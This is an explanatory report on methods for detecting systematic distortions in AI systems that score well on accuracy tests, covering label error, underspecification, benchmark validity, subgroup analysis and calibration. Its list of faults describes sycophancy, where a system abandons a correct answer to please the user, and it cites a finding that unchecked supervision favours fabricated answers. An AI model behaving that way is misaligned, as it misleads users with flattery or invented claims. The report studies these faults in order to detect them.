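# Validation methods for detecting systematic distortions in AI systems that pass accuracy tests

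## What accuracy tests measure and what a systematic distortion is

The accuracy test is the most familiar check on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It measures the share of test cases the system gets right, using cases whose answers the testers already know. The score is easy to understand and makes systems easy to compare. But a system can get nearly every test case right and still mislead its users in one direction. It may sound more certain than it should, defer to whoever is asking, or make most of its few mistakes on the same group of patients.

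Statisticians, laboratory scientists, drug manufacturers and bank supervisors all look for errors of this kind, but the meanings of "accuracy", "precision" and "bias" vary from field to field.

### How a held-out test works

A machine-learning model learns from examples called training data. A good score on those examples would show little, because the model may have memorised them. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025), a guide for people who check insurance models, describes the usual remedy, a held-out test, which means training the model on one part of the data and comparing its predictions on the rest with the known answers.

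Testers can divide the data into training and test cases in several ways. They can pick the test cases at random. They can hold back the most recent period, which gives some idea of how well the model works on later data. Or they can split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used as the test. With all three methods, the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans is usually tested on other scans from that hospital.

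A reference label is the answer that testers treat as correct. Some labels record an event, such as whether an insurer had to pay a claim, but often people read each case and decide on the label. For these annotators, the International Actuarial Association recommends written instructions, independent labelling of the same cases by several people, a check on how far they agree, and expert review of medical or legal material. These steps make labels consistent but cannot guarantee that they are correct, because annotators who share a mistaken belief will agree on the wrong label.

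For a yes-or-no decision, a two-by-two table holds the whole result. Suppose a system reads 1,000 chest X-rays, and the reference labels put disease in 100 of them:

| | Label: disease | Label: no disease |
|---|---|---|
| System answers "disease" | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| System answers "no disease" | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Three figures come out of the table:

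- Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the output matches the label: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system catches: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears: 855 / 900, or 95%.

Accuracy counts missed disease and false alarms together, while sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. If all 65 errors in the example were missed cases, accuracy would still be 93.5%, but sensitivity would drop to 35%.

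Machine-learning researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and report it with "precision", the share of positive answers that are right (here 80 out of 125, or 64%). Metrologists, who study measurement, use "precision" to mean something else.

### Random and systematic error

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in AI* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts bias, which distorts a result systematically, with random error, which may distort a result on any one occasion but "balances out on the average". The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) similarly defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements; the rest is systematic error.

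The first part of the measurement standard ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), uses "trueness" for the closeness between the average of a large number of results and the true value, and "precision" for the closeness of independent results to each other. Precision depends only on random error, so a method can be very precise and badly wrong. The standard uses "accuracy" to cover both trueness and precision, whereas in machine learning the word means the share of predictions that match their labels.

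ISO explains that its committee coined the term "trueness" because the existing words caused problems. "Accuracy" once meant only what is now called trueness, but many people took it to include random error as well. Doctors and lawyers, among others, objected to "bias". The standard still uses "bias" for the expected result minus the true value.

A short piece of algebra connects the two kinds of error. Let X be a result, θ the true value, and b the bias, so that b = E[X] − θ, where E means the long-run average. The error of a single result splits into a random part and a fixed part:

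X − θ = (X − E[X]) + b

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2b(X − E[X]), averages to zero, because X lies above its own mean as much as below it. That leaves

E[(X − θ)²] = Var(X) + b²

In words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Testers often use mean squared error to score models that predict a number.

Suppose two scales each weigh an object of exactly 1,000 grams. Scale A is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 20 grams. Scale B reads 20 grams too high on average, with a standard deviation of only 1 gram. Their mean squared errors are 400 and 401, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Averaging 100 independent readings from each scale reduces Scale A's mean squared error to 4, but Scale B's stays above 400 however many readings are averaged.

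The same identity explains why a developer might knowingly choose a biased method. With a small sample, accepting a little bias can reduce the variance by more than it adds in squared bias, as Danks and London point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). Many common training techniques make this trade, often rightly. A low mean squared error therefore doesn't prove that bias is absent.

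Repeating the measurement under the same conditions won't expose a systematic error either, because scale B gives almost the same wrong answer every time. Finding the error requires changing the conditions or using a known weight. The statistical model in ISO 5725 includes a separate bias for each laboratory, but ISO notes that this bias is relative to the overall average, not the true value. Comparing laboratories can therefore reveal one that differs from the others, but not a fault they all share. The same presumably applies to AI models that learned from much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

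ISO also allows for bias that varies with the level of the quantity being measured. A scale might read high for light objects and low for heavy ones, yet show no bias on average across the whole range. An AI system that overstates risk for younger patients and understates it for older ones could likewise show no bias on average.

ISO 5725-1 covers only results on a continuous scale, so applying it to yes-or-no decisions, let alone paragraphs of text, is an analogy. The analogy holds for the effect of more data. A larger test estimates more precisely how often a system goes wrong, but the system still goes wrong in the same way.

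### Distortion, bias and the forms they take

A systematic distortion is an error that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so more data do not average it out. This report does not use the shorter word "bias" because it has too many meanings. Besides its statistical meaning, it has one from *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which follows ISO in defining bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups.

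Philosophers also disagree about what "bias" means. In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly treats it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker when the defender was at fault, for both teams equally. His errors follow a pattern, but few people would call him biased. Kelly also allows a neutral sense of the word, as when a coin is biased, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any such sense. The disagreement matters little for testing, because the referee's calls are a systematic distortion whether or not he favours anyone, and a tester would want to find them.

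An epistemic (knowledge-related) distortion is a systematic distortion in what a system reports, how sure it sounds, or what it leads users to believe, relative to what the evidence supports. It can occur even if no sentence in the output is false. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece, describes two ways this can happen. A system may cite real documents that do not justify its conclusion, making the conclusion seem better supported than it is. Or a weakly supported answer may lose its signs of uncertainty when it becomes part of a polished document. The article does not estimate how common either problem is.

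*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the problem persists even when a system is factually accurate, because a finished answer that shows no doubt, conflict or evidence leaves the user nothing to evaluate. Taken at full strength, this would make almost any fluent answer suspect, so the claim is too broad to test. A tester needs a fault that one system can have and another lack. Experiments are also needed to find out whether readers actually come away with false beliefs.

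More specific faults are easier to test for:

- Overconfidence: a system claims to be 95% sure of a set of answers and gets 70% of them right.
- Sycophancy: a system solves a sum correctly, then changes its answer when the user says that he expected a different one.
- Overgeneralisation: a trial in 40 men with mild asthma turns into the statement that the drug helps people with asthma.
- Selective omission: a summary gives the benefit that a study found and leaves out the liver damage in the same results table.
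- Reliance on a shortcut: an X-ray system responds to the mark of a portable scanner, which staff use for the sickest patients, and hardly at all to the lungs.
- Error that falls mainly on one group: a skin-cancer system misses far more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin.

These categories overlap. For example, a shortcut may cause an error that falls on one group, and overgeneralisation often happens through omission, since the quickest way to widen a claim is to drop the words that limit it.

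### Verification, validation and assurance

Suppose a hospital orders a tool that summarises discharge letters in under 200 words, in plain English, within ten seconds. Verification means checking that the developers built the tool to specification. Someone counts the words, times the output and scores how plain the language is, so a summary that leaves out every side effect could pass.

Validation checks whether a tool is fit for its use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework follows the 2015 edition of the quality-management standard ISO 9000 in defining validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". (ISO replaced that edition in May 2026 with *Quality management* (2026), which modified some of the definitions.) The requirements therefore depend on how the tool is used. The International Actuarial Association gives the example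 of a model that informs a human underwriter, who decides whether to insure someone and at what price. That model will probably be tested differently from one that makes the decision alone. For the hospital, validation would have to establish whether a family doctor who reads only the summary would treat the patient properly.

An accuracy test is one of several kinds of evidence for validation. A draft ISO/IEC technical specification (2025) adds formal methods (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) and simulation as complements to testing.

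Assurance is the wider process of giving people other than the developer justified confidence in a system. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources borrows a British definition, under which assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Communication matters because the hospital did not build the tool and probably cannot examine its internal workings. Independence also matters, and NIST lists it as best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it.

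### Every distortion is relative to a reference

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, and stress that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. They imagine a self-driving car whose training data come entirely from Pittsburgh. The car may show no bias by the standard of driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased by the standard of its intended use, driving across the United States, because it has learned one city's habits. It would pass a held-out test made of Pittsburgh journeys, because that test would apply only the Pittsburgh standard.

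Whether a belief is true is also a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. The review of Kelly's *Bias* points out that people long ago followed good evidence to the false belief that the sun went round the earth. By the same reasoning, an AI system that faithfully reports a mistaken medical literature is inaccurate but not epistemically distorted. If a system states a lucky guess as settled fact, it is distorted even though its answer is accurate, and a test that scores only the answer will mark it correct.

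In measurement, too, nobody has direct access to the true value, so ISO uses an "accepted reference value" in its place. This value can be derived from scientific principles, assigned or certified by a national or international organisation on the basis of experiments, or agreed on through collaborative experiments. When none of these is available, ISO uses the mean of a specified set of measurements. Annotators' labels are mostly closest to this last option, since they record what a particular set of readers tended to say. If the radiologists who labelled a set of scans tend to miss a disease in women, a system that learns to miss it too will agree with the labels and score as accurate.

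The test's own labels are therefore never enough to reveal a distortion, though they often remain part of the method. To detect overconfidence, testers compare the system's stated confidence with its share of correct answers. To detect sycophancy, they need the answer the same system gives when the user expresses no opinion. Detecting omission and overgeneralisation requires the full source text, and detecting a shortcut requires someone who knows which features should affect the answer. Testers cannot detect an error that affects one group until someone records who belongs to that group. When the labels themselves are faulty, testers need a standard from outside the test, such as a biopsy or the patient's later outcome.

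## Theory: why a high accuracy score can hide a distortion

An accuracy test can miss a distortion for at least four reasons. The score counts errors without recording their direction or whom they affect. The labels may contain the same error that the system makes. Models that work in different ways may get the same score. People may also use the score to draw conclusions about something the test doesn't measure.

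### Averaging hides direction and rarity

Suppose two systems classify the same 1,000 social media posts, 500 of which contain misinformation. Each makes 100 errors, so each is 90% accurate. System A misses 50 of the posts that contain misinformation and wrongly flags 50 that don't. It flags 500 posts, so it correctly estimates the prevalence of misinformation at 50%. System B misses 100 posts that contain misinformation and wrongly flags none. It flags 400 posts, so it estimates the prevalence at 40%.

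With N cases, FP false positives and FN false negatives, the two quantities are:

accuracy = 1 − (FP + FN) / N

estimated prevalence − true prevalence = (FP − FN) / N

Accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in the prevalence estimate depends on their difference. An accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees only that the estimate is within 10 points of the truth.

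The same thing happens with real labels. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label 500 texts for misinformation. The model labeled 77.6% correctly, but its estimate of misinformation's prevalence was off by 9.0 percentage points. On a toxicity task, it labeled 56.6% correctly and its prevalence estimate was off by 34.8 points, which implies that about nine in ten of its errors went in the same direction.

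Comparisons between groups are even easier to distort. If a system overlooks hate speech more often when the author is a woman, a researcher who relies on its labels will underestimate how much of it women post relative to men. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

A distortion can also be too rare to move the score much. Suppose an X-ray system is 90% accurate for patients without a pacemaker but misreads every patient with one, and 1% of the patients in the test have one. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 0%, or 89.1%, which is a loss of 0.9 points. The loss can't exceed one point, because patients with pacemakers make up only 1% of the test.

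In a test of 1,000 cases, chance alone can move the score by more than 0.9 points. The standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points either way. A tester would need roughly 4,300 cases to reduce the margin to 0.9 points, and would also have to know that the system should have scored 90%, which nobody knows about a new system. The tester could still find the distortion with 1,000 cases by checking the patients with pacemakers separately. There would be about ten of them, and the system would be wrong about all ten. This check would usually fail for a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, because a random test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such case.

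### Labels that share the system's error

Suppose that the radiologists who tend to miss a disease in women label 1,000 scans. The disease appears in 100 of the scans, and the radiologists overlook 30 of those, all in women. System C learned from the same radiologists and overlooks the same 30, while System D finds all 100. Measured against the radiologists' labels, System C scores 100% and System D scores 97%, but their true accuracies are 97% and 100%. A developer who chooses by score will choose System C, and further training on these labels would teach System D to miss the same 30 cases. Having the same radiologists label more scans would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

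Labels can also record the wrong quantity, as when a health-care algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. People's judgements can also get into the inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Test images from the same clinics would also contain the ink, so relying on it would raise the score. In practice, the classifier would be used to help make the diagnosis, before anyone had marked the lesions.

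*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves a result about cases where the supervisor lacks the resources to check an answer. In its example, a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The system should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But a supervisor who can't check sees the same plausible answer in both cases and gives it the same reward. Training therefore pushes the system the same way in both cases, so it cannot learn to answer in one and abstain in the other.

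The proof does not show which way the system will go. Mason and Anand observe that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to none, which favours fabrication, much as a test that gives no credit for abstaining favours guessing. The whole argument assumes that nobody has the time or resources to check, since an annotator with an afternoon and a library catalogue could tell the two cases apart.

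Using a second AI model to check the labels helps less than one might hope. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) report that leading models tend to go wrong on the same test items, and that more capable models make more similar errors. This undermines an old statistical method that estimates how often observers err without using true labels. The method relies on the pattern of agreement among three or more observers, and it works if each is better than chance and their errors are independent given the truth. AI models that share training data and design don't meet the independence condition, and when they all make the same mistake, the method counts it as agreement on the truth.

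### Underspecification: equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues argued that much of machine learning has a problem they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. For example, one model may have learned the proper features and another a shortcut. If both predict the label equally well in the available data, the held-out score cannot distinguish them.

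The model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details of training such as the starting values and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in their seeds, then gave them stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour. In one experiment, they pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%.

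The stress test used sentences that mention a person identified by profession and a second person, with wording that makes clear which of them the pronoun refers to. The researchers measured how much changing the pronoun's gender shifted each model's answer, and correlated that shift with the percentage of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted its correlation.

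The training data probably pushed every model toward the stereotype, and the seed affected how far. Even the lowest correlation was well above zero, but the models differed more than we would expect if the data alone had determined the stereotype.

The same study trained an image classifier 50 times. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the runs. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

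These models are old, but the effect persists. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, changing only the random seed. They measured word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly. The six runs differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings from many speakers. The run that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

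The seed also affected some groups more than others. On a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by 4.68 points between runs. The confidence interval that developers would normally report from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training. The study covers only one family of models, in English, with six seeds, so its exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

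*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found more stability. Its 50 training runs of small language models with different seeds mostly followed very similar courses, with a few outliers, in performance on general tasks, what the models had learned about language, and the phases of training. Runs can look alike on all of these and still differ in how they treat particular groups, so the two findings are compatible.

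*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined several medical tasks and found that models that fit the data equally well can make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Models with greater capacity disagreed less, because they were more accurate.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two training runs that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction on only 20% of cases. That is the lowest agreement possible, because two models that are each right 60% of the time must both be right on at least 20% of cases. If each were 95% accurate, they would have to agree on at least 90% of cases. Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement, but the cases on which the models disagree may still all come from one group of patients.

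### Construct validity: measuring something else

A score can accurately measure performance on a test and still be poor evidence for the claim people base on it. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts examine the remaining 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its authors claimed to measure, what task they set, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

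Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Language models wrote at least some of the questions in 31.2% of the papers and graded at least some of the answers in 17.1%. Either practice could introduce errors that models share.

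The percentages are approximate because most papers had a single main reviewer, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

One of the reviewers' examples shows how a gap between test and claim can produce a distortion. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with larger numbers, so a model could do well on these questions and then make mistakes in an engineer's calculations. Even if every test answer were marked correctly, the claim that the model is good at mathematics would be too broad.

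*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the classic way to check construct validity. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). Convergence alone proves little, since scores can rise together because the questions have leaked into the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that models did markedly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and they suspect leakage.

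Another check removes the information the test supposedly requires. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) did this with medical benchmarks in which each question combines a short case history with one or more images. Without the images, models that had scored about the same on the full questions scored very differently. Their similar scores had hidden how differently they depended on the images.

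*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that additional training on medical material made models less consistent, less fair and worse at extracting information, in ways that accuracy did not reveal. Good results on a stress test can also hide a problem. The paper warns that a heavily compressed model may look stable because it keeps the same answer when testers alter the question, but it may have failed to pick up the change.

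The gap between what is measured and what is claimed remains once a system is in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses self-driving cars. For years, companies testing these cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and every disengagement, that is, each time the automatic system gave up control of the car. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile can be misleading, because a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably record fewer than one that tests downtown, even if its cars are worse. The reports also left out simulations and testing on private roads.

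National crash reports have a different gap because they don't include mileage. If one company reports 20 crashes over four million miles and another reports 10 over one million, the first has half the crash rate. Even these rates are little help in judging which company is safer until someone has checked that the roads, the weather and the definition of a crash were comparable.

Lin and colleagues suggest that evaluators write down the claim they want to support, then specify what data it requires, including the opportunities for failure and the conditions of use. They call this an "evaluation contract". Their position paper contains no new measurements, and nobody has yet shown that such contracts improve evaluations.

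### Correcting an estimate with a validated subsample

If the purpose is to estimate a total or an average, a researcher can remove the distortion from the estimate without improving the system. Experts label a small random sample, which reveals how far the system's labels are off on average:

corrected estimate = average AI label over all cases + average of (expert label − AI label) over the sample

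This time, System B labels 100,000 posts, half of which contain misinformation, and puts the prevalence at 40%. Experts then label 400 of the posts, chosen at random. In a typical sample, they find about 40 misleading posts that System B labeled as sound, so the correction adds 10 points and raises the estimate to 50%. The margin of error is about 2.9 points. It would be 4.9 points if the researcher used only the 400 expert labels, so System B's labels contain useful information even though they are biased.

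Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related method. Neither method needs assumptions about how the AI system makes errors, because both measure those errors directly on the sample. Less accurate AI labels widen the interval but don't make it invalid. *PPI++* (2023) refines prediction-powered inference by weighting the AI labels according to their quality.

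On the misinformation texts, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9.0 points, and correcting it with 100 expert labels reduced the average error to zero. Individual corrected estimates still varied, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On the toxicity task, the AI labels were so poor that using them helped very little.

Experts can label a larger share of the difficult cases than of the easy ones, provided that the researcher knows each case's probability of selection and divides its correction by that probability. Every case must have some chance of selection. Dell and Rambachan warn against the common practice of labelling only texts that contain certain keywords, because the system may make different errors on texts without them. For a yes-or-no label and a reasonably accurate model, they estimate that a couple of hundred careful expert labels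 are often enough.

The method also requires the sample to come from the same population as the cases under study, because a correction measured on last year's posts may be wrong for this year's. The AI labels must not depend on the expert labels used to correct them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if a researcher trains the model on the cases the experts labeled, its errors on those cases will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the expert-labeled cases into parts and measuring the errors on each part with a model trained on the others.

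Above all, the expert labels must be correct. If the experts miss the same 30 women as System C, the correction is zero and the distortion remains. Dell and Rambachan accept that validation labels with arbitrary errors cannot correct a model with arbitrary errors.

The correction also applies only to the overall estimate. System B still passes the same misleading posts, and an accurate figure for the whole collection doesn't help a reader who sees one of them. The method isn't much use for finding rare faults either, because a random sample of 200 patients would include only about two with pacemakers.

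### Would a better or larger accuracy test be enough?

A larger test would solve only some of these problems. It reduces sampling error, which makes a small drop in the score easier to tell from luck, and it gives a rare fault more chances to appear. But the score still cannot reveal the direction of the errors, because System A and System B would score 90% on a test of any size.

A very high accuracy score limits how large the overall distortion can be. At 99.5% accuracy, an estimate of prevalence can be off by at most half a percentage point. The distortion can still be large for a small group, since the five errors in 1,000 cases could all be on the only five patients with a rare disease.

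If the labels in a test set are faulty, making the set larger does not help. Better labels would help, such as biopsy results instead of radiologists' opinions. But someone has to suspect the existing labels first, and a high accuracy score measured against those labels gives no reason to suspect them.

Ginjala and colleagues tested the reply for underspecification. They enlarged their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, which made the confidence interval for a single run nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds. More than doubling the training data to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the seed's influence, though not on every measure. Adding more data of the same kind, from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, increased the spread. For a developer who has already trained a model, the useful step is therefore to test it on recordings from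 a different source, even if there are fewer of them.

Fixing a mismatch between the test and the claim requires different questions, because adding more of the same kind leaves the mismatch in place. With ten thousand more competition problems that use convenient numbers, the engineer still wouldn't know whether to trust the model's arithmetic. Bean and colleagues note that a small, carefully sampled benchmark can be more valid than a large one, and cheaper to run.

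## Re-analysing test results by subgroup, direction of error and confidence

A tester who keeps the system's answers, the reference labels and a few facts about each case can learn much that the accuracy score leaves out, usually without running the system again. The work is mostly sorting cases into groups and counting them. The hard parts are choosing the groups and having enough cases in each.

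### Direction of error

Counting false positives and false negatives separately takes a minute and would have distinguished System A from System B, whose errors all went the same way. For a system that outputs a number, the equivalent is to average the errors with their signs kept. If a model's predictions of hospital stays are typically off by two days, this average helps show whether they are too short for everyone or too long as often as too short.

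If errors were equally likely to go either way, 100 of them would split 60–40 or more unevenly only about 6% of the time, so a much more uneven split would be hard to attribute to chance. But an even split isn't always the right standard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a system correctly classifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. It will miss 5 patients and raise 95 false alarms, because there are more healthy people to misclassify. Those counts matter for estimating how common the disease is, but anyone who wants to know how the system treats sick and healthy patients should compare the error rates, which are equal here.

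### Subgroup analysis and hidden stratification

Subgroup analysis means scoring defined parts of the test data separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example, using a chest X-ray classifier for pneumothorax, a lung collapse in which air leaks into the space around the lung. A radiologist reviewed the cases the classifier had missed and noticed that many lacked a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The team then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

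The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The classifier's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier was much worse at finding untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

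These figures don't prove that the classifier relied on the drain, because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. A paired-input test, with the drain edited out of the same image, would be stronger evidence. But even without knowing the cause, a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would have reason to worry about the 0.77.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term "hidden stratification" for the problem that arises when a single label covers several kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and the system does badly on one of them. They tried three ways of finding these unrecorded groups.

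Experts can list kinds of case in advance and label them in the test set. Labelling a hip-fracture dataset this way showed that a classifier with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures. The dataset had only 38 subtle fractures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 96%. This method can also only reveal problems in the kinds of case the experts thought to list.

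A person can instead read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how the missing drains were found. This takes less work, but a reader can easily overlook a rare group.

The third way is to have a program cluster similar images and check whether the errors are concentrated in one cluster. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. Clustering did not help with a set of bone X-rays. Images with metal implants, which were easy to classify, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

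### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose a system is 90% accurate for men and 85% accurate for women. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.85, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group.

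Few test sets include 680 cases from a minority group. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 13,600 people to include that many. The total falls if the tester collects extra cases from the small group, and about 400 cases from that group are enough when the comparison group is very large. Testing for missed disease requires more patients, because only those who have the disease can be missed. If one in ten is ill, each group needs 6,800 patients to include 680 who are ill.

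With 100 cases per group, a tester would detect a real five-point gap less than one time in five. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" therefore means very little unless the report also gives the group sizes or, better, a confidence interval for the gap.

Checking many groups increases the risk of false alarms. If a system treats 20 groups identically and a tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the checks are independent. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, but this raises the number of cases needed per group from about 680 to about 1,300. Testers need less data if they name a few important groups before looking at the results, or search for weak groups in one half of the data and confirm them in the other.

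### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

Choosing groups in advance doesn't help if the records lack the attribute that matters. Researchers have therefore developed slice discovery, an automated search for groups on which a system performs poorly.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched for subgroups on which a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays performed poorly. A general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. A clustering program then sorted the images into 15 groups using those numbers and the classifier's predictions, without the correct labels or the patients' records. Most groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but the search consistently found some below 60%. The dataset also recorded 20 attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, but splitting the results by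 these attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low.

Accuracy will always vary somewhat between groups by chance. If 15 groups of 100 cases each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best and worst would typically differ by about ten points. But this test set had 22,281 images, and if they were split into 15 equal groups, the typical gap would be only about three points. A fall from 90% to below 60% is therefore almost certainly real.

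The weak groups didn't match sex, age or ethnicity, so it is unclear what they had in common. A hospital would know that the classifier fails on some patients, but not which ones to send to a radiologist.

The same study's most dramatic result came from skin lesions, where the search found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. The clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's own predictions, and in a dataset with very few cancers, any group made up mostly of "malignant" predictions will have low accuracy. The result may therefore reflect the classifier's overall rate of false alarms, which a simple count of errors by direction would also have shown, more than a problem with a particular kind of lesion.

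Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, controlled for chance more directly. They grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained, which depends partly on the equipment and image processing. They compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes and with the same mix of sick and healthy patients. Performance varied more between the real groups, at times nearly twice as much. They also argue that clustering on a classifier's internal features can miss such failures, because training teaches a network to ignore this kind of variation. The paper was under review. Its groups are even harder to describe to a clinician than clusters of similar-looking images.

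Auditors can also estimate the missing records. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts attributes such as age band and image quality from the image itself, then corrects those predictions using a small set of patients with complete records. The resulting groups have names, so an auditor can act on them, but someone must again decide in advance which attributes to look for.

### Calibration and the Brier score

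Many systems attach a probability to each answer, and a tester can check whether these probabilities match how often the answers are right. If they do, the system is calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

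ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

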